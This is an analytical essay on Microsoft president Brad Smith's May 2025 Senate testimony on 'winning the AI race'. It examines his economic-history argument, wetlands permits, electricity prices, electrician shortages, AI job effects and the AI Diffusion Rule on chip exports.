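# Brad Smith's testimony at the Senate "Winning the AI Race" hearing, May 2025

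## The hearing and Smith's overall argument

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, testified on 8 May 2025 to the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation at a hearing about artificial intelligence (AI) and US competition with China over it. He asked for more electricity and skilled workers for data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on), fewer limits on selling AI chips abroad, and regulation light enough not to delay new products. He based these requests on an argument from economic history about why some countries gain more than others from a new technology.

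Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the "Winning the AI Race" hearing. According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), it would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" on the AI supply chain could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. This wording presupposed that regulation was the obstacle. The committee divided the supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software, and chose witnesses to cover all three. Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, a cloud company that builds data centres for AI, Lisa Su runs the chip designer AMD, and Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Smith's company, Microsoft, works across most of the chain, since it builds data centres, develops some models and sells applications such as its Copilot assistant.

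The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record, opens with Cruz's argument that America had to beat China and faced a choice between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". His model was the 1990s, when Congress deregulated telecommunications and put a moratorium on internet taxes. By his figures, the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one was more than 50 percent larger by 2025. He credited virtually all of that gap to technology and shale oil and gas. Since internet law did not contribute to shale drilling, the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to light regulation.

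Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to win the same race with more help from government. She called for continued research funding through the National Science Foundation and technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She favoured very broad sales of American chips to partner countries, provided they kept the chips from China and admitted American cloud companies. She also proposed a "tech NATO" of five leading democracies and complained that President Trump's tariffs were making enemies of the allies the group would need. The official record quotes her as hoping that "our OpenAI standard" wins, which reads like an endorsement of Altman's firm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* gives the phrase as "open AI standard", which fits the contrast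 she drew in the rest of her speech between an open American system and a closed Chinese one.

Cruz distrusted the word "standards", which he called a frequent code word for regulations. He and Cantwell were closer on exports, and had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt its new limits on chip sales. Smith, who spoke last of the four witnesses, credited Cruz with the points about innovation and adoption, and Cantwell with the point about research funding.

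### From electricity to a national strategy

Smith began his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, with the distinction economists make between single-purpose tools, like a lawn mower or a smoke detector, and general purpose technologies, which change almost every sector of an economy. Most inventions are single-purpose tools. Smith classed AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity, the standard example.

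If a technology raises productivity wherever people use it, a country's total gain depends on how many of its firms, farms and offices adopt it, and how soon. Smith acknowledged that the inventor's country has an edge, but he held that the countries that gained most from past technologies were those that adopted them most quickly and broadly, not necessarily those that invented them. Britain did this with ironworking in the 1700s, and the United States did it with electricity and machine tools in the 1800s. Computer chips and software drove a third industrial revolution over the past fifty years. He concluded that the United States has to win at innovation, win at adoption across its own economy, and export its AI to allies and friends, because a country that managed only the first could lead early and still lose.

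To show what Congress could do, Smith described the industry as an "AI tech stack" of three layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of land, electricity, network connections, chips, cooling equipment and data centres. The platform layer above it consists of AI models, their training data, and the software tools for building with them. Applications such as ChatGPT and Copilot, through which most people use AI, are at the top. Smith drew a parallel with Thomas Edison's light bulb of 1878, which was of little use to a city until the city had power plants, a grid, standard circuits and appliances.

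Smith described the way the layers reinforce one another as a "flywheel". Data centres allow developers to build and run models, and other people build applications on those models. When customers adopt the applications, the market grows and attracts investment in more data centres. The whole loop therefore depends on customer adoption. Six months before the hearing, in Microsoft's *The next great GPT* (2024), Smith had written that early innovation feels like a short race but that broad adoption has usually taken decades, and that AI would probably follow the same pattern. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) describes how factories achieved the main productivity gains from electricity only after rebuilding their entire power systems to give each machine its own motor. If AI adoption is similarly slow, companies will have to pay for data centres long before applications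 earn the money back, which gives them a strong reason to want faster adoption.

The word "diffusion" had two meanings at the hearing, which caused some confusion. Smith used "AI diffusion" to mean adoption, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy or the world. The AI Diffusion Rule was a regulation the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control exports of advanced AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smith wanted the government to drop part of the rule because he wanted more AI diffusion.

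### How well the history holds up

The argument comes largely from Jeffrey Ding, who teaches at George Washington University and published *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024, though Smith named no historian in his testimony. Smith had credited Ding in his October 2024 essay. In the *Jeffrey Ding* episode of his podcast, Tools and Weapons, Smith told Ding that Microsoft had bought 600 copies of the book and that the first had gone to its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

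Ding disputes the leading-sectors theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries of its day. The IMF (2024), in a review of the book, associated the theory with historians such as Paul Kennedy. Ding examined three industrial revolutions and found the theory inadequate in each. He traces eighteenth-century Britain's lead to better iron machinery, which spread mechanisation through many trades, rather than to cotton textiles, the glamorous industry of the time. Germany excelled in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts for all sorts of goods. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but American firms used computers more widely and the United States stayed ahead.

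Smith summarized Ding's argument faithfully in outline, but with two emphases of his own. He stressed electricity most, whereas Ding told him on the podcast that machine tools were the crucial technology in America's rise. Smith also gave a broader explanation of why some countries adopt technology faster. Ding credits the supply of ordinary engineers who can fit a new technology to a particular industry, whom American land-grant colleges trained in large numbers. Smith stretched this to cover basic AI skills for every American, which may be a good idea, but the three cases don't test it.

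Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) assessed the theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review of the book for the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. Daniel Drezner was persuaded that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he doubted that the theory would help governments much, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general purpose ones, and the benefits arrive decades after the politicians who worked for them have left. He also thought that Ding had left out politics, because adoption makes losers as well as winners and Ding wrote little about them.

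The first of these doubts looks the weakest when applied to AI. Altman told the hearing that more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and he and the senators discussed uses ranging from scientific research to running a laundromat. Wide use is what one would expect to see early on, though it is not yet higher productivity. Drezner's complaint about politics is harder to answer, and it applies to Smith's testimony as much as to the book, because Smith presented adoption as a national gain and did not discuss who might lose by it.

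David Kang, another reviewer, offered a simpler explanation of the Japanese case. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it was never likely to match American total output, however well it used computers. China has about four times the American population and could match American output with a quarter of the output per head. Ding answered that Japan's challenge had been real, because at its peak its total output reached 71 percent of the American figure and its output per head about 85 percent. China's total, he added, is now around 65 percent. This answers the charge that Japan was never a serious rival, but it does not show that slow adoption of computers held Japan back, rather than its population or the long failure to reform that Kang also describes. It is hard to isolate one cause from only three revolutions. Ding's statistical comparison across a wider range of countries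 helps, but it covers only computing.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so that the technology itself drives its own spread. If it does, the analogy with those technologies fails. In Ding's account, the bottleneck is always a shortage of people with the right training. But if AI systems can do much of the work of fitting AI to a business, a country's stock of engineers matters less than it did for machine tools. Smith said in his opening remarks that the industry's aim "indisputably" has to be machines that help people into better jobs, not machines that outperform them in the jobs they have. This is a claim about what companies should build, and his historical argument depends on their building it.

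The evidence supports fairly well a modest version of Smith's claim, that a government repeats an old mistake if it focuses on inventing the best models and neglects their use.

 It does less for the stronger claim that adoption decides which country comes out ahead.

Smith and Ding differ on exports. When Cruz asked who was winning, Smith answered that the "number-one factor" would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, since 78 percent of people live in neither the United States nor China. Ding's history is about how a technology is used within a country's own economy. If a bank in Indonesia runs on American AI, the productivity gain Ding has in mind goes to Indonesia. Ding said on the podcast that a country bent on adoption should not worry much about who supplies the technology, just after Smith had remarked that a nation can do without its own chips if its supply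 is secure.

Smith therefore needed a separate argument for exports. He argued that technology markets have network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that the first supplier is hard to displace. His precedent was Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment became the backbone of many countries' telephone networks. Su added that wide adoption also helps innovation, because it attracts developers who improve the technology and so extend the lead. This argument may be right, but it concerns market share and influence, and the three industrial revolutions provide little support for it.

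### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft's interest is also plainest in this part of the argument. *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune in January 2025, said the company was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI that fiscal year. By May, Smith put the capital spending at more than $80 billion, over half of it in the United States. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries and had joined the investment funds BlackRock and MGX to raise up to $100 billion for more of it. It also had a partnership with G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries whose chip imports the AI Diffusion Rule capped.

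Smith told the senators that Microsoft worked with all three of the other witnesses' companies. Microsoft's Copilot products mostly start from OpenAI's models, and a joint board of the two companies decides whether a new model is safe to release. Microsoft was also supporting an AI centre in New Jersey with CoreWeave. "We are all in this together," Smith said of the industry. The four firms that testified had business in common, and the committee heard from no independent economist who might have questioned the history.

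Microsoft's interest in these policies does not make Smith wrong, since quicker permits, a trained workforce and open export markets could benefit both the country and the company. He was also open about the spending. The company's interest is more evident in what he left out. In his essay of October 2024, he had argued that the public would accept AI only if, among other things, technology companies behaved responsibly on competition and stayed attentive to the climate, given how much electricity data centres use. The testimony repeats the essay's history and its call for training, but it mentions neither antitrust law nor carbon emissions.

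## Electricity, permits and workers

Smith's domestic requests were mostly about how fast companies can build data centres. He told senators that the worst permitting delay in the United States came from a single federal permit, and that the country was also short of electricity and electricians.

### The wetlands permit

The Clean Water Act requires builders to get a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before filling a federally protected stream or wetland. When Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked what federal policy should focus on, Smith said that Microsoft had, at his last count, 872 permit applications in more than forty countries, and that this wetlands permit was its "number-one challenge" in the United States. It often took 18 to 24 months, he said, while state and local permits typically took six to nine.

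A company that applies for all its permits at once must wait for the last one to arrive. Cutting the federal permit to nine months would therefore let construction start nine to 15 months earlier. Getting the local permits in three months would save no time, because the company would still be waiting for the Corps, though it would help if the permits had to be obtained one after another. The figures are Microsoft's, and Smith did not break them down. The savings apply only to sites with protected wetlands, and only if electricity is available by the time the permits are.

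In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith asked for a more orderly version of the existing permit process, with reliable deadlines, standard procedures, a lead agency to guide each application, and AI tools to help officials review it. The main change for builders was instead that many of them no longer needed the permit.

This had begun two years before the hearing, when the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the Clean Water Act covers far fewer streams and wetlands than regulators had assumed. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reported a Politico analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026, which found that developers were building at least 26 data centres in streams and wetlands under streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit. In 2025 the Environmental Protection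 Agency (EPA) told its regulators to read the ruling even more narrowly. The developers of a site of more than 600 acres in Milam County, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate venture, then withdrew their application because they had concluded that they didn't need a permit. *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits* (Gerber, 2026) found the same effect in Indiana, and *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (Cline, 2026) described how the shift in wetlands policy sped up a project in Arkansas. Smith did not mention the ruling. His figure of 18 to 24 months may describe sites that the law still covered, or applications that Microsoft had filed earlier.

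The streamlined route is the "nationwide permit", which gives standing permission for every project that fits its description, whereas the Corps issues individual permits case by case (Mitchell Williams, *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act*, 2026). In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Corps to consider whether data centres needed their own nationwide permit. When the Corps reissued the permits in January 2026, it added data centres by name to the existing permit for commercial and institutional developments. The environmental group NRDC called this a new shortcut in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, but the change looks small. Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) notes that the permit's list of examples was never exhaustive, and that builders must still notify the Corps in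 advance and destroy no more than half an acre of protected water. The Corps' own announcement, *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits*, reported no major changes from 2021.

The Corps still reviews some projects individually. In April 2026 it was asking for public comment on a Google data centre, according to Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026). But the government is trying to narrow the law further. In September, EPA (2026) asked for comments on extra wording for a rule, first proposed in 2025, that would define which waters the Clean Water Act covers. Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026) estimated that the rule could take months off projects near wetlands, though state rules would still apply and would vary. In Smith's example, a builder who no longer needs the federal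 permit would wait only the six to nine months that state and local permits take, so those permits would become the delay worth reducing.

The main objection is that neighbours also learn about planned projects from permit applications. Near Canton, Ohio, the Corps approved an Amazon-backed data centre in August 2025 under a streamlined permit, with no public comment. One resident told Willson that construction equipment was already on the site when she heard of the project the following winter. Amazon replied that it tries to choose sites that avoid streams and wetlands. Where the law no longer applies, the federal government also can't pursue companies for damage, and protection depends on the state. Smith's request does not require any of this, since a permit that took nine months could still include a comment period.

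### Electricity and household bills

Smith told Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio that his industry would account for only 15 percent of the additional electricity the country would need. He gave no source or time period, and the main estimates for this decade are higher. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published a month before the hearing, projected that data centres would account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres had used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. By rough arithmetic, data centres would account for about 18 percent of the added demand in the low case and almost half in the high case.

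So 15 percent is below even the low case. It could still be right over a longer period, as electric cars, heating and new factories add more to the total, or if Smith meant only AI, not all data centres. The second reading is harder to support, because when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked afterwards how much energy Microsoft had used to train new models in the past year, the company answered that it could not yet separate AI from its other cloud services.

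Individual sites use enough electricity to matter locally, whatever data centres' share of national demand. Smith said Microsoft went from using almost no electricity in southeastern Wisconsin to being the state's largest industrial user, at roughly 400 megawatts. It helped the local utility expand its generation, then asked the state's utility commission to raise Microsoft's own rates so that the neighbours would not have to pay for improving the grid.

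When Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about household bills, Smith made two general promises. Microsoft would add as much electricity to the grid as it used, and it would manage its projects so that its activity did not raise the community's electricity price. He said a company would "wear out the welcome quickly" if it in effect taxed the neighbourhood, especially since data centres employ far fewer people after construction ends.

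Keeping the first promise helps with the second but does not guarantee it, because in much of the country the price of power depends on total demand. Many grid operators hold auctions in which owners offer to make their power plants available when needed, and every winning plant receives the price of the most expensive one required. Suppose a region needs 100 units and the most expensive plant required is priced at $50 a unit, so customers pay $5,000. A new data centre then needs five more units, which only a plant priced at $80 a unit can supply. The data centre pays $400 for them and may also have paid for its own connection, but the existing customers now pay $8,000 for the same 100 units.

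If the data centre had come with a new plant that could sell power at $50, the price would have stayed the same. Timing also matters, because a data centre that opens two years before its matching plant raises prices for those two years. The kind of supply matters too. Microsoft told the senators that it had signed contracts to add 34 gigawatts of renewable capacity worldwide, but a solar farm that matches a data centre's consumption over a year produces nothing on a winter evening. Microsoft also saw no business case for powering its data centres with more coal, which Trump was promoting. Households can also end up paying for a share of long-distance power lines, or for a plant that a utility built for a data centre that never came.

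The clearest evidence of higher prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one year's capacity auction. The estimate compares the actual auction with a hypothetical one without the data centres, and assumes that power companies would have offered the same plants in both. Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand grew fastest over the previous five years had tended to see smaller price increases, because more customers were sharing the grid's fixed costs. I think the two findings are compatible, because new demand can lower bills where there is spare capacity and raise them where there isn't, and PJM was running short.

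Fetterman asked about a plant in that region, the Crane Clean Energy Center. It is an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, had shut down and planned to restart by 2028. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its output. The reactor stands next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Fetterman told the hearing that he evacuated at the time. The agreement is a good way to keep the first promise because restarting a closed reactor adds power to the grid, and the reactor runs day and night.

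Fetterman asked whether Smith could commit that the agreement would not raise electricity prices for Pennsylvania families, and Smith replied with his two promises. Fetterman then asked him in writing to commit "as you did at the hearing". Smith wrote back that the agreement would add 835 megawatts to the PJM region, and that Microsoft was guaranteeing a customer for the power and was "fully responsible for the costs of the energy and capacity from this facility". He did not repeat the promise about household rates. In a similarly narrow answer to Markey about new power lines, Smith said Microsoft would pay for the improvements "required to serve our site".

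The written version is probably more accurate, because Microsoft can decide what it pays Constellation but not how a regional auction will affect a Harrisburg family's electricity bill. Microsoft also doesn't bear the full cost of the restart, because the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion for it in November 2025.

Smith returned to the broader promise in January 2026, when he announced *Community-First AI Infrastructure*. Under this programme, Microsoft would ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, including new power lines and substations, and would stop seeking local property tax breaks. These commitments go well beyond paying for a connection. They help most with costs that a local utility can assign to one customer, and least with the regional auction price, which no single customer's rate controls.

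### Electricians, training and research

When Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked each witness to say in five words what they needed from government, Smith began with "More electricians". In his written testimony, he called the shortage of skilled workers perhaps the biggest single challenge for data centre expansion, and put the need at half a million new electricians over a decade.

That is Microsoft's estimate, and it covers the whole country's electricity needs, not just data centres. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 electricians in 2024 and projected about 81,000 openings a year until 2034. Most of those openings replace people who retire or change trades, and the bureau expected the total number of electricians to grow by fewer than 80,000 over the decade. Half a million recruits is therefore quite plausible, and may even be low, if the figure includes replacements,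 but adding that many to today's workforce would far exceed the bureau's projection.

Smith wanted the government to direct existing education money, tax incentives and apprenticeship funds to regions with large AI projects, and high schools to revive shop classes. These requests are sensible, but they would take years to have an effect. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who started in May 2025 would qualify around 2030. Microsoft's academy with a technical college in Wisconsin aims to train just over 1,000 students in five years for jobs in computing and data centre operations.

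His other training goal was much larger but more basic. Microsoft was on track to teach 2.5 million Americans basic AI skills during 2025, partly through the farming youth organisation FFA and a course for 10,000 members of the American Federation of Teachers. In July 2025 it promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years for AI education. The number of people trained doesn't show what they can do afterwards. As evidence that AI tools help at work, Smith cited a six-week trial at the Texas Department of Transportation, whose participants estimated that they saved an average of 12 hours a week, almost a third of a working week.

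Smith asked for more money for the National Science Foundation and the universities it supports. Six days earlier, the White House had proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half. Senators Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico attacked the administration's research cuts. Smith avoided criticising the president but warned that the country risked taking its laboratories for granted. He was blunter in writing, telling Senator Todd Young of Indiana that cuts to basic research could delay or "even derail" American progress in AI. In January 2026, Congress rejected most of the proposed cut but did not provide the increase Smith wanted.

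Smith had less success on immigration. He told the hearing that for fifty years America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been bringing in the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital. In his written answers he asked for faster routes to residence for graduates of American universities and for action on the green card backlog. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, if the worker was outside the country.

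### Which jobs AI replaces

This training will help only if there are jobs to train for. Smith said in his opening remarks that AI must help workers, not outperform them. In his written answers, he conceded that AI "will disrupt the economy and displace some jobs", though he expected the new opportunities to outweigh many of the difficulties. The two statements are compatible, since a technology can displace some workers without outperforming everyone, but his opening remarks did not mention displacement. As evidence of the benefits, he cited a report from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

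Senator Gary Peters of Michigan pressed Altman, rather than Smith, about jobs. Peters recalled Altman telling him a year earlier that AI could eliminate more than 70 percent of them. Altman did not dispute the figure. He said societies can adapt to a great deal of change if they have time, but AI might bring change faster. He proposed releasing tools early and often so that people could get used to them. He gave the example of programming, saying that engineers now worked differently and produced far more, and that companies still hired them.

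Five days after the hearing, Microsoft announced that it would cut about 6,000 jobs, and in July 2025 it announced about 9,000 more cuts. The company said it was removing layers of management and did not say that AI had replaced the workers. It was also spending heavily on data centres, which gave it a reason to save elsewhere. The cuts are therefore poor evidence that AI displaces people, but they show that a company can promote AI as a help to workers while employing fewer of them.

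*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks and did not appear where they used it to assist them, which is very close to the distinction Smith drew. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption across the whole labour market since the release of ChatGPT. Both results can be true because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the total. Both studies cover only the first three years of these tools.

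If the payroll study is right, the outcome depends partly on how employers choose to use AI, but Smith's promise covers only what the industry builds. Microsoft sells the same Copilot to firms that want their junior staff to do more and to firms that want fewer of them. Its partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, is meant to bring workers' views into the design of its products. The only help Smith asked Congress to give people who lose their jobs anyway was training.

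## Chip exports and competition with China

On trade, Smith mainly asked the government to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on how many advanced chips a country could buy, but keep its conditions on how buyers secured and used them. Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, a week after the hearing.

### How the rule worked

Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. It in effect sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing power to train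 a leading model. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The rest, about 120 countries by Smith's count, formed Tier Two and faced caps on chip imports.

The bureau measured chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. A Tier Two country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, the same figure as in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Running that many H100s takes about 70 megawatts, less than a fifth of what Smith said Microsoft used in southeastern Wisconsin.

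The country cap was looser than it sounds because it covered only buyers without approved status. Companies could apply for that status and, if approved, their chips fell under separate limits.

| Buyer in a Tier Two country | Limit (total processing performance) | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All unapproved buyers in the country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
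| The same, if the government gave the US security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One company with "national" approval, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| A company from the US or an ally with "universal" approval | 7% of its own worldwide total in any one country, 25% in all of Tier Two | varies |

American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. To get either kind of approval, a company had to meet the qualitative standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists security checks on owners, staff and suppliers, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding standard the US government sets for its cloud suppliers.

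The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It added no limits on using American models over the internet, so a bank in Jakarta could keep using ChatGPT no matter how few chips Indonesia had.

### Why its authors wanted caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that every chip sent abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion, and that Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Model weights pose a greater risk because a thief can copy them anywhere in an instant. The bureau also set the chip caps for nationally approved companies about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so that the government could study the dangers of each generation of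 models before the computing power to build it spread. A senior official told Defense One (2025) that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts".

The White House that issued the AI diffusion rule agreed with Smith on more than the hearing suggested. It also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and said it was essential not to move the technology offshore. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the rule as an attempt to balance several competing aims in one formula. Nvidia, which sold most of the chips, called the rule "sweeping overreach".

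### Smith's case against them

Smith expected the 78 percent of people who live outside the United States and China to stay with whichever country's technology reached them first. He said that by imposing the caps, the United States had told 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American supply. He asked how a country could rely on a supplier for critical infrastructure if it was not confident the supplier could deliver. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he named Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the friendly countries affected, and warned that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips and local data centres.

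The rule's text supports Smith's point about confidence. The bureau published allowances only through 2027 and declined to give later figures. A data centre lasts far longer than that and needs new chips every few years, so a government planning one in 2025 couldn't know whether it would be able to replace the chips in 2029.

The direct effect on Microsoft is less clear. As an American company, it could have sought universal approval, which would have kept its chips from counting against any country's cap. In January 2025 Smith had said Microsoft was confident it could comply fully with the rule's security standards and still serve its customers around the world. The caps mattered more to local companies that might have built data centres with Microsoft, and to governments that disliked being in the second group. They mattered little in much of Africa, where shortages of money and electricity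 kept the number of chips well below 50,000. Smith partly recognised this when he told Cruz that the United States also needed ways of financing AI in African countries.

### What should replace the rule

The Trump administration had said before the hearing that it would rescind the rule, so late in the session Cruz asked the witnesses what, if anything, should replace it. He mentioned Nvidia's view that American chips should go everywhere, even to China, and the opposing view that the most advanced ones should not. Nvidia had no witness at the hearing, and none of the four witnesses took its side.

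Altman accepted some constraints but wanted policy to aim at "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would train its models and build its largest data centres in the United States, and put centres for running finished models in partner countries. Su asked for simple, stable rules that protect American technology while letting allies use it. Intrator put national security first and complained that the industry had too little chance to help write the old rule.

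Smith gave the most specific answer, saying he would let even the most advanced chips go to any data centre with a trusted operator, physical and cyber security, and protection against diversion. The operator would have to keep the Chinese military from using the chips or models, whatever country the data centre was in, and block uses such as designing a biological or nuclear weapon.

These conditions address theft and misuse, but not the other worry, about where the largest clusters are located. Even a well-guarded data centre in the Gulf is under the control of a Gulf government, which could change its alliances or use the data centre as leverage. Altman addressed this worry, though only by stating his company's intention. Smith's proposal did not limit where the largest clusters could be located, and having a trusted operator run them does not create such a limit.

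### Whether Huawei is a good precedent

According to Smith's own written testimony, Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early telecom equipment and defined the international standards before Huawei overtook them with its own research and Chinese subsidies. The case shows that a well-financed latecomer can displace the leaders. That is a reason to worry about China, but it gives little support to the idea that arriving first is enough.

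Smith's argument is stronger on what happens after the equipment is installed. A telephone network has equipment on thousands of towers, and operators usually add new equipment that works with the old. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from the networks of American carriers, most of them small, was expected to cost about $5 billion. Britain gave its operators until the end of 2027 to take Huawei out of their 5G networks.

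AI models are much easier to swap, as shown by Microsoft's handling of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model alarmed investors in January 2025. Smith told Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada that Microsoft barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app and kept the app out of Microsoft's store, because data could go back to China and the app produced content that people associated with Chinese propaganda. But the model itself was open, so Microsoft could analyse and alter it to remove what Smith called "harmful side effects", though testing can't prove that no such faults remain. Microsoft had offered the model to customers on its own cloud within days of the alarm, so a customer could run a Chinese model on American chips in an American company's data centre. In September 2025 Microsoft also began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot, which until then had relied mostly on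 OpenAI's.

Customers find it harder to switch cloud providers than models, because they store their records in the provider's data centres, build their security around them and train their staff on them. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched supplier each year, and Microsoft was one of the two companies it was most concerned about. Smith's argument from lock-in is therefore fairly strong for cloud services, which Microsoft sells, but weak for models. When Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked whether a country that built on American infrastructure would go on to use American applications, Altman said it probably made that "marginally more likely".

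### Who had chips to spare

Su warned the hearing that countries that wanted AI would take Chinese technology if American technology was hard to get. To supply them in 2025, China needed chips to export. A month after the hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. By comparison, Nvidia's chief executive had said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of Nvidia's previous-generation chips in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so.

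China could promise data centres but could not yet supply many. This weakens Smith's claim that the fastest would win the race, at least for chips. The danger remains, because Chinese output could grow and a country that felt slighted in 2025 might remember it. The export controls also contributed to the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Smith and Su instead concluded from DeepSeek that constraints push engineers to find other methods. Both views can be right, since a laboratory may use scarce chips cleverly and still achieve less than it would with plenty.

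American buyers were short of chips too, an objection to exports that Smith did not discuss. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American university or start-up doesn't get, at least until factories expand. But chips are useful only with electricity, and in late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was having chips in stock that he could not plug in because he lacked powered buildings. Where power is the bottleneck, sending chips to a country with spare power takes little away from American users. Smith could have made this argument for exports from his complaints about permits and power at home, and it would have been a good one, but he did not connect them.

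### What replaced the caps

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department also promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Both were slow to come, and in late August 2026 the unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers, still included instructions for applicants on the per-country allowances. When reports suggested that the old system was returning, the department said that new export rules were coming but denied that it was reviving the Biden rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

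The government soon adopted the policy of promoting AI exports that Smith had asked for. In July 2025, Trump signed an order making it American policy to support the worldwide use of the country's AI (Federal Register, 2025). The order also set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages. The Commerce Department then began to assemble a menu of packages to promote to allies, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*.

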